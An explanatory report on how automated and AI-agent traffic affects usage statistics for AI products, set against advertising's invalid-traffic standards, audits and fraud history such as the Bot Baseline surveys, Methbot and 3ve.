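# Bot traffic and inflated usage figures in measuring AI adoption

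## What AI usage figures count and how automation enters them

AI adoption is the extent to which people and organisations use artificial intelligence. No one can observe it directly across a whole country, so researchers, investors and governments infer it from counts that computers already keep, such as accounts that sent a message, visits to a chatbot's website, text that a model processed and app downloads. Software running with no person at the keyboard now produces much of the activity behind these counts. Bots made 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for about a fifth of the web, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Automated activity distorts these figures when they are used to count people, but it is a large part of the work AI does and belongs in any measure of that work.

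### One price comparison

Since November 2025, ChatGPT has had a feature for shopping requests such as finding the cheapest offer for a particular phone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the assistant asks a few clarifying questions, reads retailers' product pages and produces a buyer's guide after a few minutes.

In *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) measured how much machine activity an online shopping task sets off. They built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 real product offers and gave AI agents 91 tasks, such as finding the lowest price for a Samsung phone. An *AI agent* is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task over several steps, often for a particular person. In the updated tests, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took an average of 25 steps per task, where a step is one action such as opening a page, clicking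 or scrolling. It worked for 128 seconds and read about 148,000 tokens per task, roughly the length of a novel. A *token* is the unit of text that AI models process and AI companies bill for, roughly a short word or part of one. At OpenAI's prices for developers, each task cost $0.40.

Chatbots in everyday use often answer without searching the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs donated by 613 users of four chatbots and found that ChatGPT searched the web in only about 6% of its exchanges. When it did search, it sent three queries on average and got back 43 page addresses for a single prompt. An assistant need not open the pages in its search results. In the tests behind *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), an Anthropic agent received 1,890 source records over 18 research runs and never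 used its tool for fetching pages. Other assistants do fetch content. Cloudflare's *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* gives the example of one that pulls images, documentation and articles from dozens of unrelated sources for one response.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told a conference audience that a shopper might go to five websites and the shopper's agent to 5,000, Search Engine Land reported. The measurements above are all far below that for an ordinary question, although Peeters and colleagues let their agents visit only four shops.

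### Where the task leaves a trace

When the person's account sends a message, the AI company counts that account as an *active user*, meaning an account or device that took a defined action, such as sending a message, within a week or a month. The weekly count rises by one if this is the account's first message that week and otherwise stays the same, no matter how many shops the assistant goes through. The token count rises by about 150,000 either way.

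OpenAI decides which of its usage records to publish. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from free and paid personal accounts, but excludes enterprise use and Codex, the company's coding agent. A price comparison made from an office account would therefore be missing. ChatGPT's Pulse feature can also suggest a guide unprompted, based on past conversations, which increases token counts without the user sending a message.

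The shops, meanwhile, see *requests*. A request is one call from a browser or program to a server, and a single page can take many of them. Analytics tools and researchers use different rules to group requests into *visits*. Microsoft's analytics tool Clarity ends a visit after 30 minutes of inactivity, according to Microsoft's *Why do I see different numbers in Google Analytics & Clarity?*. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reconstructed ChatGPT use from the browsing records of American households and allowed up to an hour between page loads of the same conversation. It also had to exclude background requests, since one conversation sets off many.

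A *bot* is any software that makes requests to a website or service without a person operating it at that moment. The term covers programs with very different purposes. OpenAI lists GPTBot, which is a *crawler* (a bot that collects pages in bulk, for a search index or to train AI models), OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User, which visits a page because a user has just asked about something. Browsing agents are also bots, and they operate websites much as a person would. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that these agents may run in the cloud or in the user's own browser.

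The number of requests an online shop logs for one question depends on which AI assistant is used. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites and tagged every address so they could trace each request to the question that prompted it. The median was one request per question for OpenAI and Anthropic, and six for xAI. xAI's software also identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 that the team checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting providers. A shop owner reading the log could easily mistake the requests from one xAI question for visits from several shoppers at home.

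The log can also undercount readers. Chen and colleagues found that all three companies store pages they have fetched and use the copies to answer other users' questions, in some cases for a day or more. One request may therefore represent one reader or many, and the shop cannot tell which.

Google Analytics removes traffic from known bots, which Google identifies through its own research and a list maintained by an advertising trade body. Site owners cannot switch this off or see how much traffic it removed, according to Google's *Known bot-traffic exclusion*. This kind of filter should catch a bot that identifies itself by name. An AI agent using a normal browser is harder to catch, and the length of its visit won't distinguish it from a person. In the 720 visits that *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) analysed, the median visit lasted 43.6 seconds for AI agents, 39.4 for people and 4.4 for simpler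 bots.

Outside traffic estimators don't have a complete log of visits. Similarweb, a firm that sells such estimates, combines analytics that websites share with it, browsing data from its own consumer products, data from partners such as internet providers, and public information, then models the rest. The effect of our price comparison on its figures would depend on where the agent ran. If the agent ran in the person's own browser, on a device in Similarweb's sample, its visits to the shops' sites would look like the person's own. If it ran in the cloud, its visits wouldn't appear in the device's data and could enter the estimate only through the shops' analytics or a partner's data. Similarweb says that its algorithms detect bots. It also reports that two analytics tools on the same site can differ by up to 30%, partly because some methods remove bots and others don't.

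### Four questions for a usage figure

The same errand can be correctly described as one person, 25 steps, about 150,000 tokens or 40 cents. These figures mislead when a reader uses one of them to answer the wrong question. People commonly bring four questions to such figures: how many people use AI, how much work they delegate to it, how much load it puts on servers and networks, and how much anyone pays for it.

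The correct number of people here is one. Any count that includes the agent's shop visits as additional shoppers is too high, and removing those visits corrects it.

When people delegate work to an agent, the agent's activity is the usage to measure, so an analyst who filters it out as bot traffic loses the relevant data. Activity is still a rough measure because it includes failed attempts. On the tasks that involved finding the cheapest product, the GPT-5.4 agent described above returned exactly the right offers only 54% of the time, and its failed attempts also used tokens.

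Automation distorts load the least of the four, since a server has to answer every request whether or not a person wanted it. But load is a poor measure of how much work agents do. PitchBook, a financial data firm, estimated in July 2026 that agents were handling only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly hand to them. Osmonbekov reported the estimate in the same article that put bots above half of page requests. The estimate is rough, but a reader who took the share of requests for a share of work would still be far off.

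Revenue can stay flat while use rises. A developer would pay the 40 cents for the tokens, but someone on ChatGPT's free plan pays nothing for the same errand, and a subscriber pays the usual monthly fee. Token counts and costs also don't move together across models. When Peeters and colleagues ran the same tasks with Qwen 3.6 Plus, a Chinese model, it took in 64% more tokens than GPT-5.4 but cost less than a quarter as much.

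The table lists the main kinds of statistic, and its last column shows which way automation moves each number. Whether that shift is an error or a finding depends on the question the number is used to answer.

| Statistic | Unit | Typical publisher | Question it suits | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company user counts | Accounts or devices active in a week or month | AI companies | How many people | Up if software operates accounts; none if a user's agent just works more |
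| Estimated site visits | Visits or unique visitors | Traffic estimators | How many people, roughly | Up when agents pass for visitors; down when use moves off the website |
| Tokens processed | Tokens | AI companies and resellers of model access | Work delegated; load | Up, often steeply |
| Downloads | Copies of an app, model or code package | App stores, online code and model libraries | How many people may have tried it | Up when scripts fetch copies repeatedly |
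| Workplace dashboards | Active staff, requests, AI-written code | Software vendors, employers | Work delegated within one organisation | Up for requests and code; little for staff |
| Surveys | People, firms or working hours | Statistical offices, pollsters | How many people; share of work | Little; down if respondents overlook AI running in the background |
| Payment records | Money or paying customers | Payment-data firms, company accounts | How much customers pay | Up under pay-per-use; little under flat subscriptions |

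### Who relies on these figures

Public bodies already use several of the measures in these rows. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks chatbot use through estimates of unique visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from its AI policy team, applies this measure to the period from February 2024 to March 2026. The measure is a sensible choice for studying people's use because it mostly excludes the agent traffic described above, since an assistant that is shopping for someone visits shopping websites rather than ChatGPT's. However, it misses people who use AI only through an app or inside other software.

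*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, by Liu, Huang and Wang at the World Bank, tracks 60 AI tools worldwide using traffic data from Semrush, another estimator. Semrush assigns visits to countries by IP address, as Liu and Wang explained when they presented the work. That is reasonable for people at home, but a cloud agent that opened one of these tools would presumably be counted in the country where its data centre is. This matters more for comparisons between countries than for a world total.

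Regulators impose duties based on usage figures. Shi and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. EU law ties that status to the number of users in the Union.

Forecasters have been somewhat warier of computer logs. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, pairs ChatGPT's published weekly users with the institute's own poll of American adults. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, asked what share of US working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. According to the copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or something similar. That study surveys workers, so agent traffic alone cannot determine the answer.

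### Three sources of inflation

A usage figure can be too high because someone faked the activity, because legitimate automation was counted as people, or because the publisher defined the unit loosely. The distinction matters because fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

Faking is the oldest way automation enters usage figures. People build software that imitates users to collect advertising money, climb a ranking or impress a buyer, and they adapt when someone catches them. Even a company that looks for fakes will publish a count that includes some. According to Similarweb, Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, estimated in May 2022 that spam accounts made up less than 5% of the company's reported daily users, based on human reviews of thousands of randomly sampled accounts. Readers can ask who gains from a higher number and who outside the company has checked it.

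The shopping agent isn't deceiving anyone. It does what its user wants, and the shop may well make a sale. But it still distorts the shop's statistics. Osmonbekov reports that Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, has warned clients since 2023 that browsers run by agents inflate engagement and skew the length of visits. Agent visits need a category separate from both fraud and human shoppers, which few published figures have.

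Loose definitions can distort usage figures even without bots. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare blog post, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that "agent traffic" has passed half of the internet's total, but their figure covers all non-human traffic. They attribute 52% of crawler requests to AI training, which is bulk collection on no particular person's behalf. They also report 2.5 billion active users of generative AI, without giving the period in which they were active or explaining whether someone who uses two chatbots counts twice.

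A product's monthly user count can never be lower than its weekly count, and it can be much higher if many people come and go. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* suggests that close to a billion weekly ChatGPT users might correspond to two billion or more monthly ones. This is conjecture about data OpenAI has not published, but the arithmetic is sound. Counting downloads instead of users can reverse a ranking. According to Similarweb's *Top AI Tools by Web and App Usage (August 2025 Data)*, more people downloaded Google's Gemini app than ChatGPT's in August 2025, but Gemini had far fewer monthly users.

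## How advertising defined, filtered and audited invalid traffic

Advertisers encountered faked, automated and loosely defined counts long before anyone counted chatbot users, because they pay by the count. At $5 per thousand, a million *impressions* (single showings of an ad) cost $5,000. For much of the industry's history, the seller of the ad space also reported the number, and a seller who counted loosely earned more. The buyer could hardly check the number because the ads ran in other people's homes.

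Newspapers dealt with inflated figures first. In 1914 American advertisers, agencies and publishers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations to verify how many copies a paper sold. After congressional hearings exposed careless methods behind television and radio ratings, the broadcasting industry founded the body now called the Media Rating Council, in 1963 according to the council's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Media Rating Council*, describes it as an American non-profit that sets minimum standards for measuring media and relies on independent audits to judge who meets them.

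Search engines then began to charge per click. A firm could use up a rival's advertising budget by clicking on its ads, and a website owner who earned a share of every click could write a program to click on the ads. Advertisers sued, arguing that search companies had billed them for such clicks, and in 2006 Google agreed to a settlement worth up to $90 million.

The Media Rating Council already had guidelines for counting clicks, impressions and so on when it issued its first rules devoted to invalid traffic on October 27, 2015 (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, *2024 IVT Interim Updates*, 2024). The version now in force is its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), which the 2024 updates supplement. The council calls its standard the first and only one the industry has produced on the subject.

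### What the council calls invalid

The council defines *invalid traffic* as activity that does not meet set standards of quality or completeness, or that for some other reason is not "legitimate traffic that should be included in measurement counts". This is partly circular, since it amounts to calling traffic invalid if a measurer should leave it out. Most of the detail about what counts as invalid is in the long lists of examples that follow.

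Those lists cover more than bots. They also include taps by click-farm workers, who are people paid to tap on ads, and accidental clicks that a page tricks its visitors into making. A search engine's crawler also counts as invalid traffic, although it deceives nobody, so a high invalid share doesn't by itself show that a site has cheated. The council encourages measurers to report separately the known bots that a publisher has let in for purposes such as checking ad placement, so that they don't count against the publisher.

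The council divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. *General invalid traffic* is the part that routine checks can catch using lists and fixed rules. It includes crawlers that identify themselves, software that doesn't present itself as a browser, devices that can't display images, and ads displayed in a single pixel. It also includes traffic from data centres. Measurers must at least filter addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that they have found to be a consistent source of invalid traffic, but they must not filter out people whose connection merely passes through a data centre or who browse on a remote machine.

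*Sophisticated invalid traffic* takes advanced analysis, several kinds of evidence or a good deal of human work to identify. The council's examples include:

- phones and computers that malware operates while their owners use them for something else
- bots that pass themselves off as ordinary visitors
- ads stacked on top of one another so that only the top one is visible
- websites that give a false name in order to sell their space at a better site's price

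The boundary moves. Once an industry body can put a source on a list, the council may reclassify it from sophisticated to general.

Shared lists of bots make different firms' counts comparable. In 2020 the main one was the International Spiders and Bots List, a trade-body list that Google Analytics also uses. The Alliance for Audited Media, formerly the Audit Bureau of Circulations, which measured newspaper circulation, maintained the list at the time. A measurement firm may use its own list if it can prove to auditors that it works at least as well.

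### What comes out of the count

Every accredited measurer must remove known general invalid traffic from the counts that determine payment. Filtering sophisticated invalid traffic is only "strongly encouraged" for most purposes, but the council requires it of anyone who measures audiences by their characteristics or credits a sale to an ad. Most readers of AI user counts want something closer to a description of the audience, which requires the stricter filter, than to a count of loaded ads.

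Measurers also remove the two types from the count at different times. They can remove a listed crawler immediately. But if they rejected a disguised bot on the spot, its operator would see the rejection and keep changing the bot until it got through. The council therefore lets measurers remove sophisticated invalid traffic later and report it only as a total for the whole campaign, with any adjustment due within 14 days of the campaign's end. This secrecy also keeps customers from seeing exactly how the filter works.

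A full report has three levels. *Gross* metrics are unfiltered. *Net* metrics exclude general invalid traffic and any sophisticated invalid traffic the firm already knows about. *Total net* metrics exclude both types. Figures based on the count, such as how many people engaged with an ad, should start from one of the two net levels. But even gross metrics cover only ads that began to appear on a page, and they may omit traffic that a filter blocked beforehand. The council wants measurers to disclose such blocking and estimate its size if it is material. Firms that measure by tracking a panel of people or devices may publish only the net figure.

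The council does not allow measurers to label the net count "human". Filters miss some bots, can't classify some traffic, and don't verify that a person was present, and some invalid traffic comes from people. A firm needs the council's approval to label the count "valid" instead. The same caution is useful for any figure described as "users" or "people".

Google does not charge advertisers for clicks that its filters reject. In November 2026 it began showing them an overview of estimated savings from filtering, credits issued after billing and reports by campaign, according to *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026).

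### Traffic that nobody can classify

Measurement firms sometimes get too little information to judge whether an impression is valid, for example because the visitor's browser blocks the measurement code or a privacy setting hides the address. The Media Rating Council requires firms to give their customers a *decision rate*, which is the number of impressions they could classify as valid or invalid, divided by the number they set out to measure. In the council's example, a firm has full information about 80 of 100 impressions and enough to decide on another 5. Its decision rate is 85%, and it must report the other 15 impressions as unknown, without assuming they are valid or invalid.

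This example, with invented numbers, shows how that works in a whole report. A phone maker advertises on a news site for a month, and a measurement firm counts the impressions.

| Line of the report | Impressions (invented) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | 1,000,000 | Every ad that began to appear on a page |
| Unknown | 120,000 | Too little information to decide |
| Decided | 880,000 | Gross minus unknown |
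| General invalid | 66,000 | Listed crawlers, known data-centre sources |
| Net | 814,000 | Decided minus general invalid |
| Sophisticated invalid | 44,000 | Hijacked phones, a click farm |
| Total net | 770,000 | Net minus sophisticated invalid |

The decision rate is 88%. The invalid share is 110,000 out of 880,000, or 12.5%, because the council bases such rates on decided impressions only. Dividing by the gross count would give 11%, but would implicitly treat every unknown impression as valid.

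If the firm classified all but the unknown traffic correctly, the true number of valid impressions is between 770,000 and 890,000. It would be 875,000 if the unknown traffic had the same share of valid impressions as the rest, but there is no particular reason to assume that. Both people who care about privacy and bots trying to escape a filter hide their signals.

Ivie and colleagues tightened the rule in 2024 for this reason. Measurers must now break unknown traffic down by source and reason, and separate out the part that privacy restrictions explain, as far as they can. When the evidence supports deliberate evasion, a firm should count the traffic as invalid. Suppose that in the example 30,000 of the unknown impressions came from one app, and the firm could show that the app deliberately removed its signals. The decision rate would rise to 91% and the invalid share to 15.4%. The total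 net count would stay the same, but its maximum possible undercount of valid impressions would fall from 120,000 to 90,000.

The 2024 updates also require firms that detect sophisticated invalid traffic to report the invalid share and the decision rate for each website or app above a minimum volume. A campaign-wide average can hide a site with a very high invalid share. In MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting*, Ron Pinelli, who runs the council's work on digital standards, says buyers can use the new figures to avoid sites above a threshold they choose. The council leaves buyers to judge a site's quality.

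A low decision rate doesn't prove that a measurer is poor, since the council says a firm can defend itself effectively without seeing everything. The council restricts the rates to vetted customers because publishing them would show fraudsters where measurers have limited visibility.

### The controls behind the numbers

Much of the standard deals with how a measurement firm runs itself, which outsiders seldom think about when they read a count.

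The firm needs a traffic quality office, under a data-quality officer, that is independent of the sales staff and of the people who collect, process and report the data. The office must report to someone senior enough to change policy. Employees may not profit from invalid traffic. The firm must also vet its customers, because a fraudster can sign up as a client, run its own bots through the filter and learn which ones get caught. The council suggests asking, among other things, why a prospective client wants to measure only a small part of its traffic.

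Sampling is permitted but discouraged. A firm that checks only some impressions has to show that this works as well as checking them all and is no easier to game. It must publish the margin of error, explain it in plain language and include the sampling in its audit. Checking every hundredth impression, for example, would probably not pass, because it isn't random and a bot operator might work out the pattern.

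A website can buy traffic by paying an intermediary to send it visitors, or by paying the visitors themselves, and then sell ads against the larger audience. Some of those visitors are real. The council requires measurers to report purchased traffic on a separate line, and to report traffic of uncertain origin as unknown instead of assuming that it came unprompted. Measurers must remove purchased traffic that behaves like a robot or whose origin someone has disguised. App installs are easy to fake, so a firm that counts them must tie each valid install to a valid ad view and click. It must also check what happened after the install, because users may not have wanted an app they never open.

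The rule on *logged-in environments* is the most relevant to chatbot companies. The council accepts accounts as evidence that users are real, and treats a subscription as a potentially stronger signal than a free registration. But a platform that cites its accounts as a reason to skip other checks must support that argument with data auditors can examine and disclose how far it relies on accounts. It must also keep validating accounts after sign-up and analysing their activity, since an account opened by a person may later be run by a script.

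Measurers also have to separate out activity that they or the measured company generate, such as software tests or management-ordered transactions that inflate traffic. An AI company whose engineers run its models all day would have a lot of such activity.

When a firm discovers a new kind of invalid traffic and changes its filter, it must recheck the figures it has already reported, provided it still holds the data. It must tell buyers and sellers if the error is material, which normally means 5% or more of reported activity. If the firm in the invented example found another 55,000 impressions from a new bot network, that would be 5.5% of the gross count. It would have to tell buyers and sellers, and the total net count would drop to 715,000.

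The look-back usually covers only the 14 days before the discovery, with longer periods for longer campaigns. Two weeks is often enough to settle an advertising bill, but it would do little for someone tracking a count over three years. The earlier figures would stay uncorrected, so an improved filter could make use appear to fall.

Even so, two honest firms will sometimes report different figures for the same campaign. The council has a procedure for differences above 5%. The parties talk informally, then exchange detailed records, with a suggested 30 days to resolve the matter. If they still disagree, they can ask the council for a non-binding view. Traffic estimators that publish different numbers for the same chatbot have no obligation to follow a similar process.

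### Who audits, and what accreditation covers

The council writes the rules, and outside accountants do the auditing. When it accredited the measurement company Zefr in March 2026, the decision followed an audit by an independent accounting firm that the council had engaged, Advanced Television reported. Companies that want accreditation must disclose their methods to customers, meet the council's minimum standards and submit to audits of its design, according to IAB and MRC (2025). (The IAB, or Interactive Advertising Bureau, is the trade association for online advertising.)

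The Media Rating Council accredits specific measurements rather than whole companies. Its *MRC Accreditation Status Quarterly Update* (2024) lists an accreditation for Integral Ad Science, a firm that checks ads for buyers, that covers the filtering of sophisticated invalid traffic on internet-connected televisions for particular video metrics. The update also lists GroundTruth as having lost accreditation for its location data after withdrawing from the process. According to Google's description of its click counts, their accreditation does not cover reports by geographical location. A buyer therefore learns little from "Accredited by the Media Rating Council" in a sales brochure without knowing which measurement is accredited.

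Auditors verify that a firm removes general invalid traffic, the less demanding kind of filtering, whenever they accredit a count. A firm can earn a separate accreditation for detecting sophisticated invalid traffic, but it has to cover every applicable category.

The auditors certify that a firm follows the rules and can show its evidence, but not that the resulting number is free of bots. Adalytics, a firm that investigates online advertising, has reported finding ads that went to bots that openly identified themselves as bots.

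### Where AI agents fit

The 2020 rules treat each visit as serving either a person or someone who wants to fake a human visit. Software that shops for its owner fits neither description very well.

An AI assistant may read a phone review for a user while an ad loads beside the text. A routine filter will probably remove the ad impression if the assistant runs in a data centre or identifies itself, but not if it operates the user's own browser. The council's sophisticated category includes automated browsing from a device that a person also uses, but its examples are infected machines and automation that somebody has paid for. They don't include a tool that the device's owner turned on to save time.

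If a person sends a bot to look for a phone and it loads a page with an ad, the advertiser could reasonably refuse to pay, since no one saw the ad. The publisher could answer that the visit reflected more interest than most, because a person had requested it. Better detection would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what an ad impression is for.

The dispute has already cost a publisher money. Digiday reported that a mid-sized buyer stopped all its advertising on Salon, an American news site, because a jump in visits by agents had led Integral Ad Science to raise an invalid-traffic alarm.

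The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026), dated July 8, lists the question among its "grey-areas". The council wants a way to distinguish agent activity in which a human is involved, which it calls "agentic validity". It also lists the harm to publishers when crawlers gathering training data raise the share of their traffic counted as invalid. This could make a site look fraudulent because AI companies are collecting its content. The council expects more crawlers that identify themselves, more that use false names and more bots that imitate human behaviour.

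None of this changes the rules yet. The document mainly maps seven existing standards, including the 2020 one, onto nine principles for auditing AI, such as transparency and reliability. It covers how measurement firms use AI in their own work and how AI affects media audiences, a narrower subject than the title might suggest. It sets no rules for counting the users of AI products.

In July the Media Rating Council expected to complete new standards in phases through 2026 and early 2027. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 10 the council said it would release a first draft for public comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second by the middle of the year, and that it gave no reason for the delay. The new standards will cover invalid traffic, among other topics. Until they are complete, auditors have the 2020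 text and the 2024 updates to work with.

In May 2026 IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published draft guidance on managing AI crawlers and other bots. The draft sets out the ways publishers can control access to their sites, with the trade-offs and running costs of each, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for public comment* (2026). TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots* (2026) reports that many publishers had no formal strategy. Controlling access is separate from deciding which visits to count, but a publisher that follows such advice will know more about which bots visit and why, which should help with counting later.

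Academic libraries have moved faster. They judge whether a journal subscription is worth its price partly from usage reports that publishers prepare under a shared standard called COUNTER. The standard used to exclude AI use. NISO's *COUNTER Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Usage Tracking* (2026) explains that this became untenable because researchers now send agents to read and mine articles for them. NISO's *COUNTER Metrics Releases Findings from AI Usage Consultation* (2026) reports that COUNTER's organisers drafted guidelines for tracking such use in December 2025 and released the findings of their consultation in March 2026. Libraries have much more reason than advertisers to count agents' reading, because they pay for research to get done, while advertisers pay for attention.

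### AI companies' figures against the same list

AI companies have some advantages over a website that sells ads. They run the service themselves and can log everything that passes through it, so they don't need to estimate a total from a sample. Many of their users sign in, and some pay, which the council regards as a stronger sign of a real account. Tokens sold to developers also have a check that user counts lack, because customers are billed for them and will complain if the count is too high. That check doesn't cover tokens a company gives away or uses itself.

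There is also some disclosure of scope, such as OpenAI's description of what its Signals data leave out. The council would want any measurer to provide such a description, along with much more.

An AI company typically announces only that some hundreds of millions of people use its product each week, whereas an advertiser would get a gross count, the amount removed, the share that nobody could classify and a net count. Readers can't tell whether the company removed, or tried to remove, accounts operated by scripts. It may well have done so, since fake accounts use computing power that costs money. But if readers can't see how the company filters accounts, they have no way to compare its total with another company's, or with its own total from a different year.

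Such announcements also lack the other controls. Companies don't usually say how they treat their own staff and test accounts, or how many users came through a free offer or a bundle with another product, the nearest equivalent of purchased traffic. They give no margin of error, no promise to restate old totals when the method changes, and no outside auditor's opinion on the count. The people who publish the number often benefit from its being large, and there is no outward sign that an independent office handles the data before it reaches them.

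The missing net figure and the unknown share are probably the most serious gaps when counting people. The separate lines, including one for automated use, would be more useful to someone measuring how much work AI does.

Advertising may bring the first audited numbers to chatbots. Rijo reports that the standards the council plans for 2027 are meant to cover the measurement of ads inside conversations with language models. Accreditation under those standards would apply to the ads, while the chatbot's user and token counts would remain the company's own figures.

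## How well advertising's filters and audits worked

A measurement firm can follow every rule in the council's standard and still count bots as people. To find out how often that happens, researchers need another way to tell which visits were automated. Some have applied a stricter test to real campaigns and assumed its results were correct, which works better for estimating how common bots are. To judge the filters themselves, it is better to check how they classify known bots, as other researchers have done.

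### The Bot Baseline surveys

The best-known surveys are the four Bot Baseline studies by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, and White Ops, a bot-detection company now called HUMAN Security. Participating advertisers attached a *tag* to their ads. A tag is a short program that runs in the visitor's browser when the ad loads, looks for signs that software is operating the browser, and reports back to White Ops. White Ops kept how its test worked secret, which makes the test harder for bot operators to evade but also means outsiders can't check how often it mistakes a person for a bot.

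*The Bot Baseline* (2014), by White Ops and the ANA, measured bot traffic in 181 ad campaigns that 36 companies tagged in August and September of that year. Bots accounted for 11% of impressions for display ads (banners and similar ads on a page) and 23% for video ads, which cost more and so pay fraudsters better. White Ops applied those shares to worldwide spending of $40 billion on display and $8.3 billion on video, and estimated a loss of $6.3 billion for 2015.

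| Survey period | Advertisers | Bots in display ads | Bots in video ads | Projected worldwide loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sep 2014 | 36 | 11% | 23% | $6.3 billion (2015) |
| Aug–Sep 2015 | 49 | Little change overall | Little change overall | $7.2 billion (2016) |
| Late 2016 | 49 | 9% (desktop) | 22% (desktop) | $6.5 billion (2017) |
| Aug–Sep 2018 | 50 | 8% (desktop) | 14% (desktop) | $5.8 billion (2019) |

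According to White Ops and ANA's *2015 Bot Baseline* (2016), the bot rate had hardly moved, and the projected rise to $7.2 billion came from the assumption that digital ad spending would grow by 15%.

The tag could measure only the ads that carried it. In 2014 advertisers chose which campaigns to enter, and some agencies and publishers refused to allow the tag. The last survey, White Ops and ANA's *2018-2019 Bot Baseline* (2019), left out search ads, paid social media and the large platforms that restrict outside measurement. Among the remaining ads, White Ops could run its full test on fewer than half of the impressions it saw. For mobile video bought directly from a publisher, the share was 29%. Where the full test won't run, measurement firms often use an invisible one-pixel image, which lets them do little more than count impressions and check them against lists.

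Bots were also only part of the false audience. Counting them alone would have missed about two thirds of it in one 2014 video campaign. Of the campaign's nearly 90 million impressions, 29% went to bots and another 64% went to *adware*, software that plays ads on people's computers, often where they can't see them.

Suppliers also reacted to being watched. White Ops announced that the 2014 survey would run through August, then secretly kept measuring through September. One advertiser's bot share was 41% on August 2, fell to 4% two days later, and was back at 38% by September 9. In a separate case, a brand complained to a supplier whose traffic was more than 90% bots. The supplier began sending that brand people paid to look at ads, but kept sending bots to everyone else.

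White Ops concluded that its 2014 figures were too low. That may be right, but the 2015 survey had no advance announcement and its average was almost the same, so the 2014 announcement probably had a modest effect on the overall figure.

Of the 28 advertisers that returned from 2014 for the 2015 study, every one that had started with a bot share above 10% improved, and all 11 that had started below 5% got worse. White Ops and ANA took this as a reason for constant vigilance. But extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever advertisers do in between, so the same pattern would be likely if an advertiser's bot share in a given summer was partly luck, such as whether one bad supplier got into its campaigns.

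Bots' share of ad traffic had fallen by 2018, and filters probably helped. White Ops and ANA reported that 90% of participants used accredited fraud detection and that convincing bot traffic had become harder and more expensive to buy. However, their survey excluded sophisticated bots that a filter had stopped or that the advertiser hadn't paid for, so the 8% bot share it found isn't directly comparable with the 11% measured across all display impressions in 2014.

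### Two schemes that got past the filters

Methbot ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 1,900 rented servers, according to a US indictment unsealed in November 2018. A data-centre filter should have removed all of its traffic, but such filters rely on records of who holds each internet address. The operators had leased more than 650,000 addresses and registered many of them to look like home connections. The servers loaded ads on fabricated pages labelled as belonging to more than 5,000 real websites. Software moved a fake mouse, scrolled, stopped videos partway through and made each "visitor" appear logged in to Facebook. White Ops noticed a shared signature in the traffic, traced it to these addresses and published them in December 2016 so that ad companies could block them.

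The operators of 3ve (pronounced "Eve") had less need to forge IP address records because many of their ad requests came from home computers, where their malware opened hidden browsers. White Ops and ANA estimated that the operators controlled over a million devices at any one time. They also took over blocks of other people's IP addresses and stopped detection tags from running correctly. No single company could shut the network down, so Google, White Ops and other firms pooled what they knew and worked with the FBI, which helped dismantle it in 2018.

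Both schemes ran for about two years or more while filters were in use, and investigators needed to see traffic from many places to understand them. Each AI company sees only its own accounts, so if someone spread fake accounts thinly across several chatbots, each company might have too little evidence to notice.

### Known bots and accredited vendors

In March 2025 Adalytics avoided the problem of deciding which visitors were bots. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* draws on the stored records of three crawlers, so every visit in the data was automated. None of them existed to earn ad money:

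- HTTP Archive's crawler records how websites are built. It announces itself, works from Google's data centres and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013.
- URLScan.io's crawler checks websites for security threats and often presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.
- An anonymous company's crawler visits about seven million websites a month, also under the name of a normal browser.

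The records contained ads for thousands of brands and public bodies, including the US Navy. Code in the Navy's ads referred to a charge for bot avoidance, which suggests that the Navy was paying extra to avoid showing its ads to bots.

Adalytics also checked the verdicts of a tool that Integral Ad Science sells to publishers. Across more than 1,200 websites between 2019 and 2024, the tool labelled URLScan.io's bot as human 77% of the time. It labelled HTTP Archive's openly declared bot as human 16% or 17% of the time (Adalytics gives both figures). During a single visit to a Swiss news site in 2022, the tool classified the same bot 57 times, 40 times as a bot and 17 times as human.

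Missing roughly one in six visits from a bot that identifies itself is much harder to excuse than missing a disguised bot. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, compared the self-identified bot to "a person-shaped sock puppet that is holding up a sign", according to PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals*.

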